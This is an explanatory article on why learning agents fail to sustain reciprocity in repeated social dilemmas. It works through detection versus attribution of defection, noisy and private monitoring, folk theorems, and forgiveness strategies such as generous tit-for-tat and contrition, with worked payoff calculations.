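# Partial observability and the failure of learning agents to detect or attribute defection

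## What must agents observe and remember for reciprocity to work?

Reciprocity means cooperating more with those who have cooperated and less with those who have defected. It is one of the standard explanations of why self-interested parties cooperate. When two of them meet repeatedly, the one who cheats today can expect less help tomorrow. Biologists and economists have modelled reciprocity for decades, and researchers have also studied it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that learning agents that each pursue their own reward tend to cooperate little and end in poor outcomes.

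Reciprocity can fail in two ways. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) write in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that individuals must keep track of their past interactions and also find the right response to them. An agent may fail to keep track because it did not see what its co-player (the other agent in the game) did, mistook an accident for malice, could not tell which member of a group was to blame, or forgot. An agent may also have all the evidence, and a policy flexible enough to use it, and still never learn the right response. The two failures look the same from outside, since everybody defects in both cases, but better sensors or more memory can fix only the first.

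### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. To defect is to benefit oneself at a greater cost to the others. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R = 3. If both defect, each earns P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two agents who both reason this way earn 1 each instead of 3.

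*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) identifies such games using inequalities. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 > 5). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both.

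The calculation changes when the same two agents play repeatedly. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each agent gives a reward that arrives one round later, relative to the same reward now. δ can also represent the probability that there will be another round. Tit-for-tat, the simplest reciprocal strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

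*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares a selfish agent's options against tit-for-tat for these payoffs. Always cooperating earns a total of 3/(1 − δ). Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.6 the three totals are 7.5, 6.5 and about 7.8, so the agent does best by alternating. At δ = 0.8 they are 15, 9 and about 13.9, so it does best by cooperating. Above δ = 2/3, a purely selfish agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player, but only because that player knows what happened in the previous round.

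### Agents that learn

A learning agent must find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the rewards it receives, without being given this arithmetic. Two common families of methods are Q-learning and policy-gradient learning. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the long-run return of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. In policy-gradient learning, the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly, so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely.

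Most experiments on social dilemmas start from independent learners, which learn only from their own observations and rewards and treat everyone else as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues explicitly adopted this assumption as a form of bounded rationality, because it spares each agent from reasoning about how the other learns. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent whose co-players have fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and that its best solution is a best reply to them. But in these experiments the other agents are always learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing and this equivalence no longer holds.

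### What an agent sees

A matrix of four payoffs leaves no room for an agent to look the wrong way. The model that does is the partially observed Markov game. In the version that Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, use for two players, it consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
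- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions;
- a reward function for each player, which also depends on the state and both actions;
- an observation function for each player, which takes the state and both actions and returns a probability distribution over what that player observes.

The observation function determines how much a player can see of what its co-player does. If the function always returns the co-player's action, the player sees every defection. If it returns the same distribution of observations whatever the co-player does, the player can't see the action directly, and any evidence of it must come later, through its effect on the state or on the player's own rewards.

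Leibo and colleagues define a narrower observation function that depends only on the state and the player's identity. A player can therefore detect a co-player's action only through its effect on the part of the world in view. In their grid games, each agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so an apple taken outside that area did not change what the agent observed.

Both papers write the policy as memoryless, a function of only the current observation. Garrido-Merchán's definition of the same kind of game lets the policy depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far, which in practice means a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal state from step to step. He also explains why history matters more here than it does for a lone agent that observes only part of its environment. A lone agent can summarize its past as a set of beliefs about the world.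 Those beliefs are not enough when there is a co-player, because the co-player's next action depends on its own history, which the agent has never seen.

Game theorists classify repeated games by monitoring, meaning what the players learn about past actions. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees the actions. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal of them, as when two firms cannot see each other's output but see the same market price. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal, so the players may disagree about what happened and cannot be sure what the others believe. Mistakes can be classified similarly. In an execution error, an agent does something it did not intend, but everyone sees the act, so their records still agree. In a perception error, an agent misreads what its co-player did, and from then on the two hold different records of that round.

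It also helps to distinguish detection, which is establishing that somebody defected, from attribution, which is establishing who did and whether it was on purpose. CleanUp-lite, a two-player game that Meulemans and colleagues used, illustrates the difference. Apples grow in an orchard, but more slowly the dirtier a nearby river gets, and either player can spend time cleaning the river or leave the job to the other. A player that has done its share and still finds the river filthy has good evidence that the other is free riding. With three more players, it would have equally good evidence that somebody shirked, but it couldn't tell who from the river alone. Even with two players, it can't tell from the state of the river whether the other one shirked or tried to clean and failed.

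### How responsive must a co-player be?

The donation game makes it simple to work out how much of this information reciprocity needs. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means incurring a cost c to give the co-player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and defecting means doing nothing. The payoffs are then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. As *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out, they satisfy R + P = T + S, so defecting saves a player c whatever the other player does. A single threshold for δ therefore covers every case. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not satisfy this equation (3 + 1 is not 5 + 0), which is why alternating and permanent defection stopped being profitable at different values of δ.

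Suppose the co-player looks only at the agent's last act, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* calls this a reactive strategy and represents it as a point (p, q) in a square, with tit-for-tat at the corner (1, 0), always cooperating at (1, 1) and always defecting at (0, 0). The difference p − q is the co-player's responsiveness.

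Now compare cooperating with defecting in a single round, holding all the agent's later choices fixed. Cooperating costs c at once. One round later it raises the chance of receiving b from q to p, which is worth δ(p − q)b today. After that the effect is gone, because by then the co-player is reacting to a newer act. So cooperating pays only if

δ(p − q)b ≥ c.

The comparison has the same result in every round, so the agent does best by always cooperating if its co-player is more responsive than this threshold, and by always defecting if its co-player is less responsive. At exact equality, the agent is indifferent.

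Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, reach the same condition for a population whose members meet in pairs. They call the set of strategies with p − q > c/(bδ) the cooperation rewarding zone, because constant cooperation is a newcomer's best reply to a population that plays any one of them. Their δ is the chance that the same two individuals meet again.

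Noise enters through p and q. Take a tit-for-tat player that misreads the agent's act with probability ε. It answers cooperation with cooperation only when it reads correctly, so p = 1 − ε, and it answers defection with cooperation only when it misreads, so q = ε. Its responsiveness is 1 − 2ε. Putting that into the condition and solving for ε gives

ε ≤ ½(1 − c/(δb)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 0.31.

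| Misreading rate ε | p | q | p − q | Expected return, δ(p − q)b | Better reply when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.70 | cooperate |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.16 | cooperate |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.08 | cooperate, barely |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.81 | defect |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | defect |

Cooperation is worthwhile even when a co-player misreads nearly one act in three. This figure covers only the incentive to cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players who misread each other will also punish each other's punishments, and how much an agent should forgive to avoid that is a separate problem.

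Losing track of who did what can do more damage than noise. Pal and colleagues also analyse generalized reciprocity, in which an agent carries the treatment it got in its latest encounter over to whomever it meets next. Such an agent has perfect knowledge of how it fared and no use for the identity of the culprit. In a population of n, cooperation then pays only if

p − q > (c + cδ(n − 2)) / (bδ + cδ(n − 2)).

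With two individuals, this is the same as the earlier condition, and the required responsiveness is 0.37 when b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. With ten individuals it is 0.83, and with fifty it is 0.96, which leaves almost no room for error or leniency. The requirement rises because most of the reward for a good deed goes to bystanders in larger groups.

### Blindness and forgetting

Suppose next that the co-player cannot see what the agent does, either directly or through any later consequence. The co-player's next act then cannot depend on the agent's last one, so p = q. This makes the left side of the condition zero, however large the benefit b and however patient the agent (δ). The cost is still c, so defection is the best reply.

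Forgetting has the same effect. If a co-player sees the defection but retains no trace of it when choosing its next act, then again p = q. Garrido-Merchán states the general result that, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, policies that ignore the history can sustain only mutual defection, whereas a single bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat. He warns experimenters that if one algorithm uses a recurrent network and another does not, comparing their cooperation rates compares what the policies can express and reveals little about the learning rules.

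However, a "memoryless" policy can still reciprocate if its current observation includes the other agent's last action. In the matrix game that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, each agent observes the pair of actions from the previous round, so a policy that uses only this observation can play tit-for-tat. Reciprocity depends on whether information about the past action reaches the decision, whether through the agent's memory or by another route.

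So far, an agent's incentive to cooperate depends on what its co-player can see and remember. The agent's own ability to observe gives the co-player a reason to cooperate but doesn't change the agent's own incentive. Against a reliable tit-for-tat player and with a high enough δ, the agent's best policy is to cooperate every time, which requires no memory.

Learning this policy may still require memory. A Q-learner that has no memory and gets the same observation every round keeps just two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each update adds the discounted value of the next situation to the reward just received. The next situation looks the same after either act, so the two values end up differing only in the immediate payoff. Defection comes out ahead by c, even though the tit-for-tat player would have repaid cooperation one round later. A policy-gradient learner avoids this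 problem if it credits each act with all the reward that follows. Peysakhovich and Lerer faced a related problem when they trained agents with memoryless policies in a game with hidden states. They avoided methods that rely on learned values because those methods lump together situations that look alike but are worth different amounts.

### Seeing everything and still defecting

Without these obstacles, both agents see every action and have policies that can respond to the last one. But learners usually begin by acting at random, so each agent cooperates with probability ½ whether the other has just cooperated or defected, and again p = q. A co-player that could respond but doesn't creates the same incentives as one that can't. Each agent correctly finds that cooperating lowers its payoff by c and brings nothing in return, so its first updates make it cooperate less.

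Responsiveness develops to some extent during learning. Suppose δ is close to 1 and two identical agents adjust p and q by small gradient steps to increase their average payoff. As long as the co-player's responsiveness is below c/b, any extra cooperation lowers an agent's payoff, so learning reduces both p and q, each in proportion to how often the agent faces the situation it applies to. The two fall together at first. Once defection becomes more common than cooperation, q, the reply to defection, falls faster than p, and a gap opens between them even though neither agent was aiming for one.

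From p = q = ½, the pair moves along the arc (1 − p)² + q² = ½. When q reaches zero, p is about 0.29, and so is the responsiveness, p − q. With b = 3 and c = 1, responsiveness never reaches the threshold of 1/3, and cooperation dies out. With b = 5 and the same c, the threshold is 0.2, and learning stops when responsiveness reaches it, at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. Neither agent can then gain by any change, and each cooperates in one round out of eight. Tit-for-tat, which was available to both agents throughout, would have given them full cooperation.

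This calculation is idealised, with exact gradients and very simple policies, but other kinds of simulation suggest the same conclusion. Pal and colleagues let populations evolve by imitating successful members, with b = 5, c = 1 and nobody misreading anything. When individuals could use only direct reciprocity, the populations mostly cooperated at δ = 0.99 but mostly settled on defection at δ = 0.5, even though cooperation is an equilibrium of that game (a state in which no one gains by changing strategy alone) whenever δ exceeds 0.2. Imitation in a population differs from one agent learning from its own rewards, but in both cases agents could fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium that existed.

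The repeated prisoner's dilemma with full observation of the last round has become the standard test for individual learners. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) highlights two of its many equilibria, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which earn −2 and −1 per round under that paper's payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues call the cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that simply maximise their own reward. They use the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so cooperating would earn more than defecting only if the co-player's responsiveness were above about one half.

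The best evidence that the learning rule can prevent cooperation comes from changing the rule while keeping the game the same. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent anticipates its co-player's next learning step and accounts for how its own policy affects that step. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two LOLA agents with a short look-ahead, the agents learned to cooperate, even though their policies still depended only on the previous round. With a long look-ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since LOLA needs access to the co-player's parameters, which gives it information that ordinary learners lack. But neither agent observed the other's actions any better or remembered them for longer.

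*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studies agents that can simulate each other's choices before making their own. The policies available to them include one that rewards cooperation and is hard to exploit. Even with this much visibility, ordinary gradient learners did not converge to that policy and learned mutual defection. So when learning agents defect in a partially observable game, the hidden information may not be the reason. One way to check is to have the same learners play the same game with everything visible. If they still defect, hidden information was not what prevented cooperation.

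## Can cooperation be an equilibrium when actions are hidden?

When learning agents defect in a game with hidden actions, they may have failed to find a cooperative equilibrium, or the game may not have one. Economists have studied the second possibility since the 1980s and found that patient players can often sustain cooperation without seeing each other's actions. The players can lose some of the gains from cooperation, though, and how much they lose depends largely on whether they can tell who defected.

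The folk theorem covers repeated games in which everyone sees every action. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium comes as close as desired to any average payoffs that they could achieve together and that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. The easiest such equilibrium to build uses grim trigger, where everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects forever. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the patience this requires as a discount factor δ of at least (best one-round payoff − agreed payoff)/(best one-round payoff − punishment payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½. Tit-for-tat needs 2/3, because its punishment can end.

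Permanent punishment works poorly when the signal is noisy, because the signal will eventually look bad by chance and the resulting punishment will end cooperation for good.

### A cartel that punishes when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how firms could sustain cooperation when their actions are hidden. Several firms sell the same product and have agreed to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random shifts in demand that nobody observes. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced, or only that customers bought less.

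The firms agree on a trigger price. They produce their restricted shares until the price falls below it. Then, for T − 1 rounds, each firm produces the amount that is best for itself given what the others produce (the Cournot equilibrium of the one-round game), whatever the price does in the meantime. After that they go back to restraint. Suppose a firm expects profit π in a cooperative round and π₀ in a punishment round, and F is the chance that a cooperative round sets off a punishment. Its total discounted profit is then

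V = π₀/(1 − δ) + (π − π₀)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn with no cartel, and the second is what the cartel adds. A firm that secretly produces more raises its π, but it also raises F. At the agreed output, these two effects must cancel out.

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows this, so they all correctly attribute a price collapse to weak demand. They punish anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, firms could overproduce without risk and would no longer have a reason to limit output. No firm gains by refusing to join the punishment, since the best reply to Cournot output is Cournot output.

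Green and Porter illustrate this with a cartel that checks prices weekly, has a 2.5% chance of hitting the trigger in a cooperative week, and punishes for ten weeks. It would have about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars hold the cartel together, whereas the traditional reading was that they showed a cartel breaking down or fighting off a new entrant. A spell of mutual defection between agents can likewise be part of a cooperative equilibrium, so it doesn't by itself show that cooperation has failed. Experiments are needed to show whether Q-learning firms that see only a noisy price would find such a scheme.

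In Green and Porter's model, the punishment hits every firm alike. Firms control only their output of an identical product, so they cannot single out a rival even if they suspect it. The best schemes under this restriction are still fairly simple. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that firms in some optimal symmetric equilibria use only two output levels.

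### Knowing that somebody shirked, but not who

A partnership game can illustrate the losses from collective punishment. Two partners each choose to work or shirk, with payoffs taken from MIT OpenCourseWare's (2024) lecture slides on repeated games. Each earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 3 and the worker −1. The partners never see each other's effort, only whether output is high or low. Output is high with probability 0.9 if both work and 0.5 if exactly one shirks, whichever partner it is. The payoffs are expected values. Each partner's actual income depends only on its own choice and on output, so it gives no information about the other's effort beyond what output reveals.

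Shirking gains a partner 1 today and raises the chance of low output from 0.1 to 0.5. To deter shirking, the penalty that follows low output must reduce that partner's payoff by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 in today's terms. But partners who both work still get low output one round in ten, and they incur the penalty each time. This reduces each partner's average payoff by at least 0.25 a round, so each can earn at most 1.75 instead of 2.

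A scheme like Green and Porter's comes close to this. Suppose both partners shirk for two rounds after every low output. With δ = 0.9, π = 2, π₀ = 0, F = 0.1 and T = 3, the formula gives V ≈ 17.1, or 1.71 per round. The punishment lowers each partner's payoff by about 2.9, which is enough to deter shirking. A one-round punishment would reduce it by only about 1.7, and each partner would then prefer to shirk.

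The loss remains however highly the partners value the future, because the penalty must still be worth 2.5 and chance still triggers it in one round in ten. Shifting the punishment onto one partner doesn't help either. Low output is equally likely whichever partner shirked, so both must stand to lose 2.5 when it occurs, and neither can receive what the other gives up.

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, proved that every equilibrium of their game falls short of full efficiency by at least some fixed amount, however close the discount factor δ is to 1. If the players don't discount at all, efficient equilibria exist. Only the long-run average payoff then matters, and a finite run of bad rounds doesn't change it, so the partners can judge each other on ever longer records.

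### The two rank conditions

Now suppose that poor output comes in two forms. The work tends to be late when partner A shirks and flawed when partner B shirks.

| Who works | Good | Late | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only B (A shirks) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only A (B shirks) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Good output is as likely as before, so its frequency alone makes shirking no easier to detect. But the partners can now respond differently to each kind of failure. After late work, A's future payoff falls by 2.5 and B's rises by 2.5. After flawed work, the reverse happens. If A shirks, the probability of late work rises by 0.4, which lowers A's expected future payoff by 1 and cancels the gain from shirking. If both work, late and flawed results are equally common, so each partner's expected gains and losses balance out and no payoff is wasted.

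Without money to pay each other, the partners have to settle debts by letting the creditor shirk while the debtor works, which produces a total of 2 instead of 4. But the debts mostly cancel, and patient partners can carry a balance for a long time before settling it, so the waste shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin turned this difference into a general theorem in 1994. The theorem requires two conditions, individual full rank and pairwise full rank, which *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005) summarises. Both concern lists of probabilities like the rows of the table.

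Individual full rank is a condition on one player at a time. With the other players' actions fixed, each of this player's actions produces a row of signal probabilities, and no row may be a linear combination of the others. If one were, the player could switch between actions without changing the signal probabilities. The original partnership meets this condition because working gives (0.9, 0.1) and shirking gives (0.5, 0.5).

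Pairwise full rank applies to two players' rows together, with the row for agreed play counted only once, and again requires that no row be a combination of the others. This makes one player's deviations distinguishable from the other's. The original partnership fails because (0.5, 0.5) appears twice, once for each possible shirker. No choice of probabilities would let it pass, because its three rows have only two numbers each and so cannot be independent. The version with late and flawed work passes.

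If the signals meet these conditions, the folk theorem holds again despite the hidden actions. Individual full rank concerns detection and pairwise full rank concerns attribution, two problems that are easy to confuse. Patient players who can detect defection but not attribute it may still cooperate most of the time, as the partners do at 1.75, but they keep losing payoff to punishments that nobody deserved.

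The figure of 1.75 applies when the partners respond only to output. Kandori and Obara showed in 2006 that players can sometimes do better by also responding to their own past actions, which the others haven't seen. The players then no longer share a common record of the game, which is also the main difficulty with private monitoring.

### When each player sees something different

In Green and Porter's model, firms punish one another when the price is low, even though they know that nobody cheated. This is rational because they have all seen the same price, and each expects the others to punish too. Under private monitoring, firms no longer have that expectation because they don't all see the same signal.

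Suppose two players agree on grim trigger, and each misreads the other's action one time in a hundred. In the first round, A sees what looks like a defection. B was supposed to cooperate, so A concludes that it misread. B has almost certainly seen A cooperate and is about to cooperate again. If A punishes now, it ends cooperation that is very probably intact, so A does better to ignore what it saw. But B can follow the same reasoning and see that A will ignore every apparent defection. B can then defect without being punished, so the agreement gives it no reason to cooperate.

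One remedy is to let players communicate. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies players on a network who affect only their neighbours, see their own payoffs but not their neighbours' actions, and can send messages without lowering their payoffs. A folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have exactly the same neighbours. This condition again concerns attribution, because two players with the same neighbours affect the same people, whose reports may not reveal which of the two was responsible.

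Ely and Välimäki (2002) showed how players can sustain cooperation without messages when private signals are almost perfect, and Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005) developed the approach into a general theory of belief-free equilibria. Each player randomises so that the other's best options stay the same whatever the first player has privately seen. The other player then has no reason to work out what the first has seen.

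For example, in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, as before, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its co-player's responsiveness is about 0.37. Suppose each player misreads one act in ten and learns nothing more from its payoffs. To keep its responsiveness at 0.37 despite these errors, a player must be more likely to cooperate after apparent cooperation than after apparent defection, by 0.37/0.8, or about 0.46. It can therefore always cooperate after apparent cooperation and cooperate with probability 0.54 after apparent defection.

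Against such a co-player, which also starts by cooperating, a player averages 1.875 a round whether it always cooperates, always defects or mixes the two. The player therefore loses nothing by using the co-player's strategy, and it is an equilibrium for both to use it. Each then earns slightly less than the 2 a round it would get from unbroken cooperation. The shortfall shrinks as misreading becomes rarer, but it does not depend on how patient the players are.

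The weakness of this equilibrium is that both players are indifferent, so neither has any positive reason to reply at exactly these rates, and it exists only because both happen to do so. Capitaine and colleagues recount that in 2022 Sugaya proved a folk theorem for much more general private signals. His strategies use long review phases, and the players coordinate punishments by communicating implicitly through their actions.

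### Punishing on statistical evidence

Most of these proofs show that an equilibrium exists but do not give players a procedure to follow. *Test-then-Punish* tries to provide one for a milder kind of hidden information. The players agree to randomise, and everyone sees every action but not the probabilities that the other players are using. For example, two partners might agree that each will take a day off at random one day in ten. A single day off would not show that a partner had broken the agreement, but a long run of them would.

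Capitaine and colleagues have the players test whether each player is following the agreed probabilities. They keep a score for each player, starting at 1. In each round, they estimate the probability of the player's observed action from its past behaviour, divide that by the action's agreed probability, and multiply the score by the result. The estimate is a smoothed frequency, which starts at ½ when there are two possible actions. If any player's score crosses a threshold, everyone switches permanently to a punishment equilibrium.

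A threshold of 2/0.05 = 40 keeps the chance of ever punishing two honest partners below 5%. A partner who takes every day off multiplies its score by 0.5/0.1 = 5 on the first day, by 6.7 on the second and by 7.5 on the third. That brings the score to 250, so the test catches this partner on day three. A partner who takes two days off in ten instead of one would last roughly 140 days. The theory allows for very small deviations because they bring very small gains.

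The resulting equilibrium is approximate, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different fixed set of probabilities. Players need more patience when detection is slower. Players who vary their behaviour over time pose a harder problem because the score covers the whole history, so a player could build up a good record and then exploit it.

A second version deals with this by dividing the game into batches and judging each batch separately. Capitaine and colleagues show that it satisfies a relaxed form of subgame perfection, the requirement that a strategy remain a best reply after every possible history. The relaxed form requires only that the strategy be nearly a best reply, and it allows exceptions after histories that together are very unlikely. Under this requirement, batch testing holds up against every kind of deviation and achieves payoffs close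 to any that the players could agree on, as long as each gets at least its punishment payoff.

For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, however, the paper's formula gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds, and δ must be within about six billionths of 1. These conditions are sufficient for the guarantees and may not be necessary, but no learning experiment comes close to meeting them. Batch testing also eventually punishes honest players with probability one, although late enough on average to reduce their payoffs only slightly. The method doesn't solve the partnership's attribution problem, because its players can see one another's actions. Its tests identify a suspect, but it doesn't use that information, and everybody then plays the punishment equilibrium.

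### Having an equilibrium and finding it

Both Green and Porter's cartel and Capitaine and colleagues' *Test-then-Punish* begin with players who already have an agreement. Green and Porter write that their scheme is so complex and needs such close coordination that it seems natural to assume an explicit agreement. In *Test-then-Punish*, the players commit to their target before the game starts. Independent learners have no such agreement, and the folk theorem doesn't help them choose a target because it covers a vast range of outcomes. These include permanent defection, which players can sustain without any signals.

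Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, come closest to connecting the folk theorem with learning. They proved that, when actions are visible, independent Q-learners and gradient learners can settle on equilibria that approximate any payoffs in the folk theorem's range. The learners must remember enough recent rounds, take small enough learning steps, and start close enough to the equilibrium. The result extends to public signals if the equilibrium depends only on a limited number of past rounds and is strict, meaning that any player who deviates does worse.

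Game theorists' strategies for private monitoring mostly fall outside this result. Many require each player to keep updating its beliefs about what the others have seen over an ever-growing history, which a learner with finite memory generally can't represent. The belief-free strategy in the donation game needs memory of only one round, but it doesn't form a strict equilibrium, because every alternative earns the same reward. A learner that drifts from the required probabilities therefore gets no signal from its rewards to return to them.

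Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that learners already near a cooperative equilibrium will stay near it. Garrido-Merchán points to impossibility results that rule out a general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium from elsewhere when each player learns without knowing the others' payoffs. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how close to an equilibrium learners must start to be sure of reaching it. Agents that begin by acting at random may well start too far from the cooperative equilibria to have that assurance.

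## How should an agent treat a defection that may be an accident?

Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player can be worthwhile even if that player misreads nearly one act in three. But when both players reciprocate, how much they cooperate also depends on how they respond to defections that may be accidents.

### Two tit-for-tat players and one mistake

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A misreads B's cooperation as defection. A defects in the next round, while B, who saw A cooperate, cooperates again. B then copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they keep taking turns to defect until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating.

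Let x be the probability that each player cooperates in a given round. A player cooperates next if the co-player cooperated and it read this correctly, or if the co-player defected and it misread. With a misreading rate of ε, the next value of x is therefore (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x), which can be rearranged as

next x − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(x − ½).

The distance from one half shrinks by the same factor every round, so the players end up cooperating half the time for any ε above zero and below one half. The error rate affects only how quickly this happens, with the distance halving about every seven rounds at ε = 0.05 and every 34 rounds at ε = 0.01. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each player averages 2.25 instead of 3. Execution errors have the same effect, because tit-for-tat copies an act regardless of what caused it. *Intention Inference Under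 Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) credits Molander with showing in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates make tit-for-tat collapse.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and still cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. A higher g ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but if g is too high, defection becomes profitable.

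For payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the highest forgiveness rate g that deters a patient player from defecting against a cooperating co-player is 1/3, assuming errors are rare. Defecting once earns the player 5 instead of 3, but the co-player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3. The gain is 2 and the average loss is 3(1 − g), so a single defection gives no advantage as long as g is at most 1/3. Defecting forever earns 5g + (1 − g) per round, which is no better than 3 as long as g is at most ½. For other payoffs, the highest rate that deters both is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

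A generous player defects only if it sees a defection and does not forgive it. When two of them play each other, x settles at

x = (1 − (1 − g)(1 − ε)) / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2ε)).

With g = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, two players cooperate about 92% of the time, so forgiving one defection in three restores most of the cooperation that tit-for-tat loses. But 1/3 is slightly too generous at this error rate, because misreading also makes punishment less reliable. The limit on g falls to about 0.27, and two players who forgive at that rate cooperate 89% of the time.

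### Win-stay lose-shift and contrition

Win-stay lose-shift repairs mistakes without randomness. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Suppose A defects by accident while B cooperates. A earned 5 and defects again, while B earned 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. If A instead misreads B's cooperation as defection, A wrongly switches to defection and the same sequence follows. With a 5% misreading rate, two such players cooperate 86% of the time.

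However, win-stay lose-shift punishes defection only mildly. Against a player that always defects, it cooperates every other round, so the defector alternates between earning 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so with these payoffs win-stay lose-shift barely deters defection even when nobody makes mistakes.

*The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) studies contrite tit-for-tat, a strategy that depends on each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting against a co-player in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its co-player is not. If A defects through an execution error, both players can see that A has lost its good standing. B retaliates once while A cooperates, which restores A's good standing, and both players then go back to cooperating.

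Contrition fails after a perception error because the players no longer agree about who is in the wrong. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A defects to punish it. B knows it cooperated, so it regards A's punishment as unprovoked and retaliates. A believes its punishment was justified, so it treats B's retaliation as a new offence. Neither has any reason to be contrite, so they take turns defecting, as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

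### Inferring what the co-player intended

Generous tit-for-tat forgives the same fraction of defections whoever the co-player is. Mahadew and Shock wanted an agent that could judge from the evidence how much to forgive. Their game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player's intended act flips with probability ε. The agent treats the two players' intentions as a hidden state and the acts they carry out as a noisy observation of it.

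Let p be the probability, before the agent sees the latest act, that the co-player intended to cooperate. If the agent then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was an accident as

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the probability that the defection was an accident is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68. If p is 0.85 instead, the probability falls to 0.39. An accident is more likely than a deliberate defection only if p exceeds 1 − ε.

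This rule estimates what happened but doesn't account for incentives. Suppose a co-player deliberately defects in one round out of twenty, at random. The agent's prior would be 0.95, and with ε = 0.1 the rule would excuse every one of those defections. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem because its forgiveness rate is based on what a defector stands to gain.

Besides applying this rule to each act, Mahadew and Shock's agent learns the co-player's policy by counting how often cooperative intentions follow each situation, and it plans several rounds ahead. It chooses its acts by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that weighs information as well as reward. An act scores higher if its result would help the agent learn what the co-player intends or how the co-player responds.

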